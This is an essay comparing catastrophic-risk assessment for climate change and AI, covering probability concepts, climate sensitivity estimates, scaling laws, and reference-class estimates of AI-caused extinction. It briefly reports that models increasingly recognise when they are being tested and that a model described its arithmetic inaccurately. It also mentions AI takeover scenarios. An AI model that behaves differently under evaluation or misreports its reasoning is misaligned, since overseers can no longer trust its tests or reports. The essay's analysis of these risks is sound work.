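# Catastrophic Risk in Poorly Understood Fields: AI, Climate Change and Degrees of Understanding

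## What does it mean for a field to be poorly understood?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, up to the deaths of a large part of humanity or human extinction. People assess smaller risks by counting past accidents and applying well-tested theories. Both methods are harder to use for the largest risks, because there are no past human extinctions to count and the science that would explain the danger may still be young. Climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) are two such risks, and specialists understand some parts of each well and other parts hardly at all. AI is reputed to be the less understood of the two. Whether anyone can assess its dangers the way climate scientists assess those of climate change depends on what "understanding" means, and on what a probability is when there are no past cases to count.

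### Catastrophe and probability

Writers set different thresholds for a catastrophe. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) defines global catastrophic risk as the probability that, within a given number of years or decades, the world loses a quarter of its population, about two billion people today, and critical systems such as food are severely disrupted. The Black Death, which may have killed a tenth of the people then alive, would not qualify. In *Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the title term for a threat that could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. According to *The existential risk space of climate change* (2022), existential risk can mean either a subset of global catastrophic risk or the same thing.

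Two people who both put a risk at 1 per cent may disagree widely if one means per year and the other per century. A 1 per cent chance each year, if the years are independent, amounts to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, over a century.

Risk scholars also distinguish a harm from what triggers it. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to their work, follows the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in defining risk as the "potential for adverse consequences". An earthquake is a hazard, and it becomes a disaster when a village stands in the earthquake zone (exposure) and the houses are badly built (vulnerability). So researchers in a field can understand one part of a risk well and another part poorly. They may know the physics of the hazard, for example, but have little idea how societies would respond to it.

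A probability can be a measured frequency or a degree of belief. If 3 houses in every 1,000 in a city burn each year, an insurer can count them, and 0.3 per cent is a measured frequency. There is no such count for human extinction, so its probability can only be epistemic, meaning the degree of belief that the available evidence supports. That evidence may be strong or weak, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times may put the probability of heads at 50 per cent, and someone who knows nothing about two tennis players would give each the same chance of winning. Three more heads in a row should not change the first estimate, but a rumour that one player has a bad knee should change the second considerably.

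In *Climate Change, Uncertainty and Policy*, the philosopher Hopster (2021) calls this a difference in epistemic credentials, meaning how well grounded a probability is, whatever its value. Using terms from decision theory, Hopster describes a decision as made under *risk* when the probabilities are precise and have high credentials, under *uncertainty* when they are imprecise or have low credentials, and in *ignorance* when there is no relevant evidence at all.

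### Four senses of understanding

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Roughly, someone understands a topic if they hold a connected body of information grounded in fact, revise it as reasons and evidence require, and can draw inferences from it and perhaps act on it. People who call a field "well understood" usually mean one of four narrower things, and a field can have one without the others.

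Understanding a field can mean having a causal theory of it, which means knowing the mechanism. For example, as greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere, more heat stays on Earth and temperatures rise. Hopster counts this among the points on which experts have very little doubt. A causal theory need not be true in every detail. Physicists reason with frictionless surfaces and ideal gases, neither of which exists. Elgin calls such useful fictions "felicitous falsehoods". Barrett and colleagues point out that they are harmless in simple cases because physicists know how far they depart from the truth and under what conditions they break down.

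One measure of how well a field is understood is its record of successful prediction. Weather forecasters find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. Prediction can succeed without an agreed theory, as when doctors used general anaesthesia reliably for generations while its mechanism remained in dispute. It can also fail with one, since seismologists have plate tectonics and still cannot give the date of the next large earthquake. AI researchers, like anaesthetists, can make some reliable predictions without an agreed theory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, points to "scaling laws", the regular relation between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into it. The report finds no comparable record for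 forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. According to the report, no forecast of AGI's arrival had come due by early 2026, so nobody could score the forecasters.

*Agreement among specialists.* Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, discuss expert disagreement in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They say that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of catastrophe. By contrast, of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the worry. Yudkowsky and Soares read this split as a sign of technical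 immaturity but concede that it does not prove their thesis. Three people are a small sample, though the contrast with the bomb is reasonable. However, agreement is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Eighteenth-century physicists largely agreed that light consisted of material particles, and looked for the pressure those particles should exert, but their successors agreed just as firmly that light was a wave.

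*A complete list of possible outcomes.* Someone who knows nothing about horses can still list every possible winner of a race. Navaie (2026) observes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that there is no such list for AI systems, because the possible inputs and outputs of a capable general-purpose system are effectively unlimited. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of cases, so no programme of tests can "close the denominator" when nobody can say what all the cases are. An unlimited range does not by itself rule out a probability, because testers can sample the ways people actually use a system and report a failure rate for those uses. But that rate may not hold in situations the sample did not cover, which are usually the ones that matter for catastrophic risk.

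### Parameters, structures and things nobody listed

Each of these kinds of understanding can fail, and the failures call for different remedies. Suppose a woman has to drive 40 kilometres to the airport. She calculates her travel time as distance divided by average speed, but she does not know what the speed will be. If it is between 40 and 80 kilometres an hour, the drive will take between 30 and 60 minutes. Her uncertainty about the speed is *parameter uncertainty*, which means not knowing the value of a quantity in a model whose form one accepts. She can reduce it by measurement, such as checking a traffic report, and if the range stays wide, she can allow the full hour.

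But the road crosses a bridge that can carry only 3,000 cars an hour, and on holiday mornings 4,000 an hour arrive, so the queue grows by 1,000 cars every hour. Someone who reaches it after one hour waits 20 minutes, and someone who reaches it after three hours waits 60. Her formula uses a speed taken from ordinary mornings and leaves out queues, and she could time the drive on a hundred more ordinary mornings without discovering one. *Structural uncertainty* is not knowing whether the model, or the theory behind it, has the right form. It is the worse of the two kinds, because her range of 30 to 60 minutes looks as trustworthy as it did before.

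Suppose she reaches the terminal in 35 minutes but misses the flight because the clocks went forward overnight. She had worried about traffic and the bridge, but the clocks were not on her list. *Unknown unknowns* are outcomes or causes that nobody has yet thought to list. No example fits this definition exactly, since somebody has to think of it. About all she could have known in advance is that if the probabilities she gives the listed causes of delay add up to her whole chance of being late, she has given every unlisted cause a probability of zero.

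Real fields seldom separate the three so neatly. Some forecasts of AGI compare the computing power of machines with that of the human brain, and Sarma and colleagues report that estimates of the brain's capacity span orders of magnitude. The brain's capacity looks like a parameter with a very wide range, but whether the brain belongs in the formula at all is a question about structure, which a better measurement of the brain would not settle. Hopster makes the same distinction in climate research. Scientists disagreed about historical sea temperatures until they realised that the type of bucket used to collect the water had changed at some point, and that the bucket affected the reading. They had lacked good evidence, and better evidence resolved the disagreement. When the theory is inadequate, people can have plenty of data and still not know how to interpret them.

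Hopster adds that some uncertainty comes from the variability of the world itself, which research cannot remove. For example, the climate of 2100 depends partly on emissions that people have not yet decided on. Scientists cannot always tell whether they face this kind of uncertainty or a gap in knowledge that more research could fill.

### Fields without a paradigm

Structural uncertainty can affect a whole field when its members disagree about which models are worth considering. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the classic account of this condition in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that a mature science rests on a *paradigm*, a past achievement such as Newton's *Opticks* that won enough people over from rival approaches and left them enough problems to work on. Scientists in such a field share rules and standards, take its foundations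 for granted and concentrate on solving puzzles.

A *pre-paradigmatic* field has no agreed theories, methods or standards of proof. Kuhn's best example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of it as important experimenters. Some took attraction to be fundamental and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally fundamental, and a third group thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors. They were real scientists who did experiments and mostly read one another's work, but they did not agree on which observations mattered. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after jumping to it, because the bounce seemed mechanical and therefore irrelevant. Most of them eventually adopted Benjamin Franklin's theory, largely because it explained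 the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, although it never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, rival schools also spend much of their effort arguing over fundamentals. This leaves them less for building up a line of research.

Many people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, describe their own field in these terms. CeSIA's textbook chapter *AI Safety is Challenging* gives the reason that researchers disagree about the core problems and the main threats, with some expecting a takeover by AI systems and others a gradual loss of human control. Dovetail's short definition, *Pre-paradigmatic*, says that they also disagree about concepts and methods, but broadly agree on the cluster of problems that a paradigm would have to address. Sarma and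 colleagues see Kuhn's hallmarks in the disputes over AGI forecasts, and suspect that more data alone may not end them.

One small study also examined standards of proof. Navaie read ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' objectives compatible with human values, and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations. With a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as about 28 per cent, and only one person coded the papers.

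The label has two problems. First, Kuhn was writing mostly about sciences that aim at discovery, and he set medicine, technology and law somewhat apart because they answer to an outside social need. AI safety looks more like those fields. Second, in a 1969 postscript Kuhn allowed that the early schools have paradigms too, and that what changes as a field matures is the nature of the paradigm, which now identifies puzzles and supplies clues to solving them. He still thought that normal puzzle-solving begins only after this change, but his revision makes the line between immature and mature fields less sharp than whether they have a paradigm.

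With most technologies, an immature science is reassuring because it limits what people can build. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that physicists who still disagreed about the basic properties of matter could not have built a nuclear weapon. They think AI is different because companies "grow" their systems by training them and don't need to understand how those systems work inside. If they are right, companies could build very powerful AI before anyone has a theory of how it works, and someone would have to judge the danger without that theory.

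### Kind or degree

In *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shminux (2023) asks how anyone can be confident that AI will or will not cause human extinction if the field is pre-paradigmatic. One natural response is to keep giving a probability, but with a much wider margin of error. Another is to stop giving probabilities.

Those responses rest on different views of how poor understanding affects risk analysis. On one view, the difference is one of *degree*. To use invented figures, an analyst might estimate a 1 to 3 per cent chance that a dam fails and a 0.1 to 40 per cent chance of some AI disaster. The analyst follows the same steps in both cases, but the second range is wider because there is less information.

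A poorly understood field could differ in *kind* from a well understood one in two ways. First, it might need a different method. Hopster says something close to this about deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Hopster thinks such cases call for "non-standard" ways of deciding. Second, there might be no probability to estimate, even vaguely, as the economist Frank Knight held of some uncertainties.

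Where a given case falls is not always obvious. Barrett and colleagues arrange systems by how far anyone can observe and test them. At one end are systems that engineers can test directly, followed by systems too open-ended to test exhaustively, then designs that nobody has built but that resemble known ones, and finally unprecedented systems, such as superintelligent AI. They argue that some evidence is available at every stage, but that its type changes from measurement to analogy and theoretical argument. A reader could see this as a smooth scale, or could see a break at the far end, where nobody can check either the answer or the argument against experience. Very wide ranges raise a similar doubt, because an estimate of "between 0 and 100 per cent" has the form of a probability but gives a decision-maker no information.

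The argument to test is that no field is fully understood, so assessing catastrophic risk in a poorly understood field such as AI differs from assessing it in a better understood one such as climate change only in the size of the likely error. If it is right, both assessments need the same method, and probabilities apply to AI if they apply to climate change.

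## How well are climate change and AI understood today?

Climate scientists can explain why the planet is warming, but they know much less about what three or four degrees of warming would do to human societies. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, describe climate change as a chain. Economic activity produces emissions, which raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and the higher concentration warms the planet. Warming then changes things like rainfall and sea level, which harms people. Surprises can occur at any link, but scientists have probably studied the step from concentration to temperature the most. AI's chain runs from computing power and data to what a trained system can do, then to what it actually does, and finally to how that affects the people around it.

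### Forty years of climate sensitivity

*Climate sensitivity* measures the best-studied link, the one between carbon dioxide and warming. It is the long-run warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of heating, so if the sensitivity is S, a rise from concentration C₀ to C eventually warms the planet by about S × log₂(C/C₀). With a sensitivity of 3°C, going from 280 to 420 parts per million would eventually cause about 1.75°C of warming from carbon dioxide alone. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate in 1896 and got 5–6°C, which now looks too high.

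Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney produced the estimate that lasted, at a five-day meeting in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1979. Their field was young. According to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science*, the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii covered only two decades, temperature records showed no definite trend, and nobody had checked the models widely against observations.

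By 1979, climate scientists could explain how carbon dioxide warms the planet. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, a report published that year by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, put the direct heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 4 watts per square metre, give or take 25 per cent. The researchers were fairly confident of this because laboratory measurements supported their methods. The feedbacks were harder to estimate. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight.

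The panel estimated the total from five model runs, only one of them published, from two laboratories. Three runs by Syukuro Manabe's group gave about 2–3°C, and two by James Hansen's group gave 3.5°C and 3.9°C. The panel suspected that Hansen's models made some feedbacks too strong and Manabe's made them too weak. So it took 2°C as the lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's runs, as the upper bound. It then widened the range by 0.5°C at the bottom and 1°C at the top, mainly because it was unsure about high clouds. This gave 1.5–4.5°C, with 3°C the most probable value. The panel called its bounds "at best informed guesses" and admitted that an effect everyone had overlooked could overturn them.

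Those guesses remained in use for four decades. Wagner and Zeckhauser report that the IPCC used the same range in every assessment through 2013 except the one in 2007, which raised the bottom to 2°C. The next report lowered it again. The meaning of the range did become more exact, however. Charney's panel gave no probability that the true value lay inside it, but by 2013 the IPCC gave a probability of at least two in three.

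The range finally narrowed in 2020. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined three bodies of evidence: studies of how individual feedbacks work, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. They used Bayes' rule. If the errors in the three are independent, then

p(S | E₁, E₂, E₃) ∝ p(S) × p(E₁ | S) × p(E₂ | S) × p(E₃ | S).

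One starts with a prior probability for each value of climate sensitivity and multiplies it by how well that value predicts each body of evidence. A value that fits two of them but clashes with the third ends up with a low probability. Suppose three independent estimates of 3°C each have a standard error of 1°C. Together they give an estimate of 3°C with a standard error of about 0.6°C, but if all three share one mistake, the error is still 1°C. Sherwood and colleagues therefore recalculated the range under different assumptions and examined the effect of dropping a whole line of evidence.

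Their main calculation gave a two-in-three chance that the sensitivity lies between 2.6°C and 3.9°C, and the range stayed within 2.3–4.5°C in the tests. They attribute the narrower range to a better understanding of the feedbacks and to agreement between the three lines of evidence, which they judged largely independent. Most of the narrowing was at the low end, because a value under 2°C is hard to reconcile with any of the three. The high end is less certain. In an article that Skeptical Science republished, members of the team put the chance of a sensitivity below 2°C at under 5 per cent, but the chance of one above 4.5°C at 6 to 18 per cent.

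Air pollution is one reason climate sensitivity is uncertain. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* that tiny particles called aerosols cool the planet by an amount that is difficult to measure. The stronger this cooling has been, the higher the sensitivity must be to account for the warming so far, so scientists cannot determine the sensitivity from the temperature record alone.

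The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021), which drew on Sherwood and colleagues' work, gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a "very likely" (90 per cent) range of 2–5°C. The likely range is now half as wide as Charney's, so *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) seems too harsh when it says the range has not narrowed significantly since then. But the 90 per cent range is three degrees wide, the same as Charney's range, and its upper end matters most to anyone worried about catastrophe.

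Boardman and colleagues note that estimates of climate sensitivity vary more across the latest generation of climate models than across the previous one. Judged by model agreement alone, the field would seem to have gone backwards. The IPCC could still narrow its range because it had other evidence to weigh against the models.

Estimates of climate sensitivity from the past few years still differ widely. Boardman and colleagues cite one study that infers about 2.2°C from aerosol estimates and another, by Hansen and colleagues in 2025, that argues for 4.5°C. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb, 2025) tests models against satellite measurements of the gap between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. The gap grew between 2001 and 2023, and models with low sensitivity failed to reproduce the trend. This is evidence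 against the lowest sensitivity estimates, but its strength is disputed. *Climate Sensitivity*, by the blogger Rovang, describes a 2026 reanalysis that treats natural variability or wrong inputs as a more likely reason for the mismatch.

Boardman and colleagues estimated a related quantity, the warming at the moment when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 per cent a year. It is lower than the long-run figure because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm. Across 31 models, those that show more warming since 1975 also show a larger response to doubling, so the researchers fitted a line through the models and used it to estimate the response from observed warming. They got 1.81°C, with a 90 per cent range of 1.28–2.33°C. Including the record-breaking years 2023 and 2024 raised the estimate only slightly. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits*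 (October 2026) derived a long-run figure of 3.02°C from basic physics. This result is too new to carry much weight, and because it matches the value already expected, it is weaker evidence than a result its author could not have known in advance.

The participants in these disputes accept the same physics and disagree mostly about the value of one parameter, which nearly all of them place between 2°C and 5°C. But some of the disagreement is more fundamental. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025) names the response of clouds as the largest source of uncertainty. Earth's energy imbalance is also now almost double what models predicted, the magazine Eos reports, possibly because the models mishandle aerosols or the pattern of sea temperatures. If so, the structure of the models is part of the problem.

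### How the old projections fared

A narrow range is of little use if the theory behind it predicts badly. The Conversation's *40 years ago, scientists predicted climate change. And hey, they were right* checks Charney's estimate against later warming. In the forty years after 1979, carbon dioxide rose by about 21 per cent and the planet warmed by about 0.66°C, roughly the amount expected if doubling carbon dioxide causes 2.5°C of warming. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out methane and other greenhouse gases, which add warming, and aerosols, which offset some of it. It also compares forty years of warming with an estimate of long-run warming, which Charney's panel had warned the oceans could delay by decades.

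*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published from 1970 to 2007 with the temperatures that followed, and 10 matched. A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because its author misjudged how much people would emit. To test the physics separately, the researchers corrected for the actual greenhouse gases and other influences, and 14 of the 17 then matched.

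This is a good record, and few sciences of such complicated systems have one like it. But it covers only the global average and about one degree of warming. Charney's panel thought its models unreliable for particular regions, and predictions that held for one degree of warming may not hold for four.

Hausfather's correction also shows that the physics proved more accurate than the assumptions about society. Those assumptions have since proved wrong again. IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* reports that the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment, published in April 2026, drop the old high-emissions pathways as implausible. Renewable energy became cheaper than the pathways' designers had assumed, and governments adopted climate policies. These changes make extreme warming less likely for reasons unrelated to climate sensitivity.

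### Ice sheets and ocean currents

The standard definition of climate sensitivity, the best-known number in climate science, holds the ice sheets fixed. That is reasonable for a century or so, but it leaves out some of the least understood processes. Wagner and Zeckhauser note that over many centuries the full response could be more than double the usual range.

In parts of Antarctica, the ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes downwards inland. As the edge retreats, it reaches deeper ground, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster, so retreat may cause further retreat. Some glaciologists also think that very tall ice cliffs would collapse under their own weight. Nobody has observed this on a scale that would matter for sea level, so modellers have to decide whether to include it. For very high emissions, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gives a likely sea-level rise of 0.63–1.01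 metres by 2100, but says that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. The report attaches no probability to the higher figure, which depends on processes that may not occur. Measuring today's ice more accurately would only partly resolve that uncertainty.

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Meltwater and rain make the surface water less salty and therefore lighter, so less of it sinks. A weaker current then brings less salt north, which weakens it further. Physicists have understood this feedback since the 1960s, but they do not know how close the real current is to a *tipping point*, the threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going. Instruments have measured the whole current continuously only since 2004.

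Different methods give very different answers about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) looked for statistical signs of instability in sea temperatures since 1870 and estimated a collapse between 2025 and 2095. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker et al., 2025) tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions. The current weakened in all of them, but winds over the Southern Ocean kept it from stopping completely. The first method assumes that surface temperatures are a good proxy for the current's strength, and the second assumes that the models don't overstate its stability. In 2021, the IPCC had "medium confidence" that the current would not collapse abruptly before 2100, a rating that reflects the quality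 of the evidence as well as the likely outcome.

### From warming to catastrophe

The members of Charney's panel did not consider themselves competent to judge the future of human society, so they left society out of their report. Other researchers have since studied it, but they have made much less progress than the physicists.

Economists estimate the harm with a *damage function*, a formula that converts degrees of warming into lost output. They usually assume that losses grow with the square of the temperature increase, though some assume exponential growth. Wagner and Zeckhauser show two such curves that agree at 4°C, above which the exponential one rises much faster. Nobody has the data to choose between them, because no modern economy has experienced warming on that scale.

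Economists who add up losses sector by sector usually put the cost of about 4°C of warming at less than 10 per cent of world output in 2100, compared with a world without climate change. If average incomes have grown several-fold by then, people would still be far richer than today. Critics object that these models leave out war and mass migration, so they can't be used to estimate the probability of war. Defenders reply that a war over food would require a food shortage, and the models predict only modest losses in farming. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but only if the losses are modest everywhere. Average losses could be small even if one country had a famine, and a war over food there could involve neighbours with nuclear weapons.

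Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, explains why this last link matters so much. Extreme warming could cause a catastrophe quite directly, because the heat in parts of the world would exceed what the human body can survive, though people might save themselves with air conditioning or by moving. But warming on that scale would require very high emissions for a very long time, or feedbacks much stronger than scientists expect. More moderate warming is more probable, but it might become a global catastrophe only through a complicated series of events, such as food shortages that lead to violent conflict or epidemics. These series are largely without precedent, and much of the uncertainty about climate catastrophe comes from them.

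Baum sees the same pattern in research on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. In 1983 a simple one-dimensional model predicted cooling of up to 35°C. Later three-dimensional models lowered this to about 10°C, a much better estimate of the hazard. Estimates of the human consequences had a weaker basis. In a famous 1983 article, the astronomer Carl Sagan supported his claim that farming would be devastated with a private communication from two people. Researchers have since run proper crop models, but have hardly studied the effects on economies and politics.

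Baum concludes that climate change should count as a global catastrophic risk until research rules that out. He defines such a risk as an event with any chance of exceeding the severity threshold for a global catastrophe, and calls the risk *nontrivial* if that chance is large enough to matter. Almost any large upheaval passes the first test, since it has some tiny chance of ending in disaster. The second test is the one that matters for policy, but it requires a probability that Baum does not estimate.

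Experts agree far less about how warming would affect societies than about the physics. Baum cites Frame and Allen, who call climate change "tough, but endurable", and Mark Lynas, who thinks a global collapse of societies is probable at 4°C. Both could be right if, as Beard and Kemp (2024) argue in *Existential Change*, 3°C might be manageable in a cooperative world where people trust their institutions but catastrophic in one full of conflict and inequality. If so, climate physics alone cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on politics.

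Some of the ignorance is avoidable. Beard and Kemp report that IPCC assessments mention warming of 3°C or above less often than its likelihood justifies. They attribute this partly to the 2015 Paris Agreement, which drew research towards its targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, and partly to the difficulty of studying a climate so unlike today's. They also think years of attacks by the fossil-fuel industry have made scientists wary of sounding dramatic. Part of a field can therefore be immature because few people have worked on it, which doesn't show whether its questions could be answered.

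### What AI researchers can predict

Scaling laws let AI researchers predict one quantity well. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and its *training loss* measures how badly it does so. As developers use more computing power, C, the loss falls along a smooth curve,

L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−b),

where L₀ is the error that no amount of computing removes, and a and b are constants that researchers find by training small models. OpenAI described a striking success in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It fitted such a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

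Scores on general measures of ability also rise fairly regularly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so extending the trend would have given about 166 for September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month. This is a good forecast, but it is only one. Before April 2024 the best score rose only about half as fast, and extending that earlier trend would have given a badly wrong forecast.

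In both cases researchers fit a curve to past results and assume it will continue. Charney's panel, by contrast, had a mechanism but no clear warming yet to check it against.

### What they cannot predict

Researchers may know a model's loss and still not know what it can do. The GPT-4 report also describes a test that asked models to judge whether a bet was sensible when the person made it, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

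Sudden jumps in AI ability are surprising partly because of how people measure ability. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and earns a mark only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time, it writes the whole answer correctly in 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of cases. At 95 per cent per digit, that becomes 60 per cent. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. This makes the jumps less mysterious, but they can still be dangerous. If a dangerous task has ten steps and fails when any step fails, the risk depends on how often a model completes all ten, and that rate can rise suddenly.

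The strongest AI systems have also become difficult to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The figure was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

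The figures also depend on the statistical method. When METR corrected its modelling assumptions in March 2026, some recent figures fell by up to 20 per cent, although the AI models had not changed. Estimates of the growth rate also differ, from a doubling every 89 days since 2024 in METR's January 2026 table to one about every four months in later estimates by other groups. Over a year, the time horizon would grow about 17-fold at the first rate and 8-fold at the second.

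Climate scientists have measurement problems too, but AI researchers face two that climate scientists do not. AI tests often have to be replaced because models reach the maximum score, and models can behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio, warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in real use, and that models now more often recognise when they are in a test.

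Researchers also usually cannot explain why a model did what it did, although they know every number inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school, which did not match the steps the researchers had traced. The tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is progress for a young science, but it is far from a theory that researchers could use to predict what a new model will do in a new situation.

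Predicting how people will respond to AI is no easier than predicting how they will respond to climate change, and the evidence goes out of date faster. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a randomised trial in which METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR's staff began to study tools from later that year, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they were afraid of being assigned to the group that had to work without AI. Within about a year, participants had changed too much for the same design to work.

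According to the post, the evidence on AI risk will probably never be as robust as the evidence that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but scientists could still reach agreement in time. Arrhenius's work was also speculative, and a consensus on warming took about eighty years to form. AI may give researchers new evidence much faster, and some old questions already have answers, such as whether people would connect AI agents to the internet. This is encouraging, but answers about today's systems help with the larger danger only if later systems resemble them.

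How much the social link matters depends on the kind of AI catastrophe. Baum treats "runaway" AI as an exception to his pattern, because the destruction would be complete and would not need a long series of social failures. If that is the main danger, the system's goals and capabilities matter most. In milder scenarios, such as a war that AI helps to start, the outcome depends on governments and institutions, as it does with 3°C of warming.

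### Where the two fields overlap

Climate change and AI are each understood well in some respects and poorly in others. Physicists can calculate the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and engineers can predict a training loss, far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance that moderate warming ends in the collapse of civilisation or the chance of an AI catastrophe. Neither of these last two estimates can draw on a tested model or a record of past forecasts, and experts disagree about both. Calling climate change "well understood" and AI "poorly understood" compares the strongest part of one field with the weakest part of the other.

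Climate scientists still have a better understanding of what leads to harm than AI researchers do. Temperature is one of the necessary causes of climate harm, so a limit on how far the planet will warm also rules out some of the worst outcomes. Training loss, the quantity AI researchers understand best, has a much looser connection with danger. Two models with the same loss could behave very differently towards the people who use them, so developers who know the loss in advance still have to find out how their model behaves.

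| | Climate: stronger parts | Climate: weaker parts | AI: stronger parts | AI: weaker parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal theory** | Greenhouse heating and the main feedbacks | Ice-cliff collapse; how societies break down | The training procedure | Why a trained model acts as it does |
| **Record of prediction** | Global temperature: 14 of 17 projections, after correction for emissions and other influences | Timing of tipping points; damage from high warming | Training loss; overall test scores over about a year | Particular abilities; effects on society |
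| **Agreement among specialists** | People are warming the planet; sensitivity is very likely 2–5°C | Whether 3–4°C could end in collapse | Bigger training runs lower the loss | Whether superhuman AI would be catastrophic |
| **List of outcomes** | Global temperature, on a single scale | Chains of famine, conflict and disease | Scores on a fixed set of tests | What a capable system might do outside the tests |

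## How can anyone estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened?

Analysts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened by counting older events that resemble it or smaller versions of it, or by splitting it into steps and estimating each step separately. Each approach gives good estimates for some risks, and analysts have tried all three on AI.

### Reference classes

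A *reference class* is the set of past cases an analyst uses to estimate the probability of a new one. A car insurer might use every driver in a customer's city, or only drivers of the same age with the same type of car. The narrower class resembles the customer more closely, but it contains fewer accidents, so its accident rate is less certain. The insurer has no statistical rule for choosing the right class.

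In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to estimate the probability that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Nobody has built such an AI, so Freitas-Groff collected things it might resemble and estimated how often each leads to extinction, or to something comparable, over fifty years.

| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
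| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0–0.056% | 0.005% | An AI that pursues goals may do more damage than an accident |
| Newly intelligent species | 0–67% | 6.7% | Animals may die out for reasons that don't apply to AI |
| Inventions that looked threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | Which inventions count is subjective |
| AI systems so far | 0–0.1% | 0.07% | Future systems may be very different |
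| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% | A defect is not an extinction |

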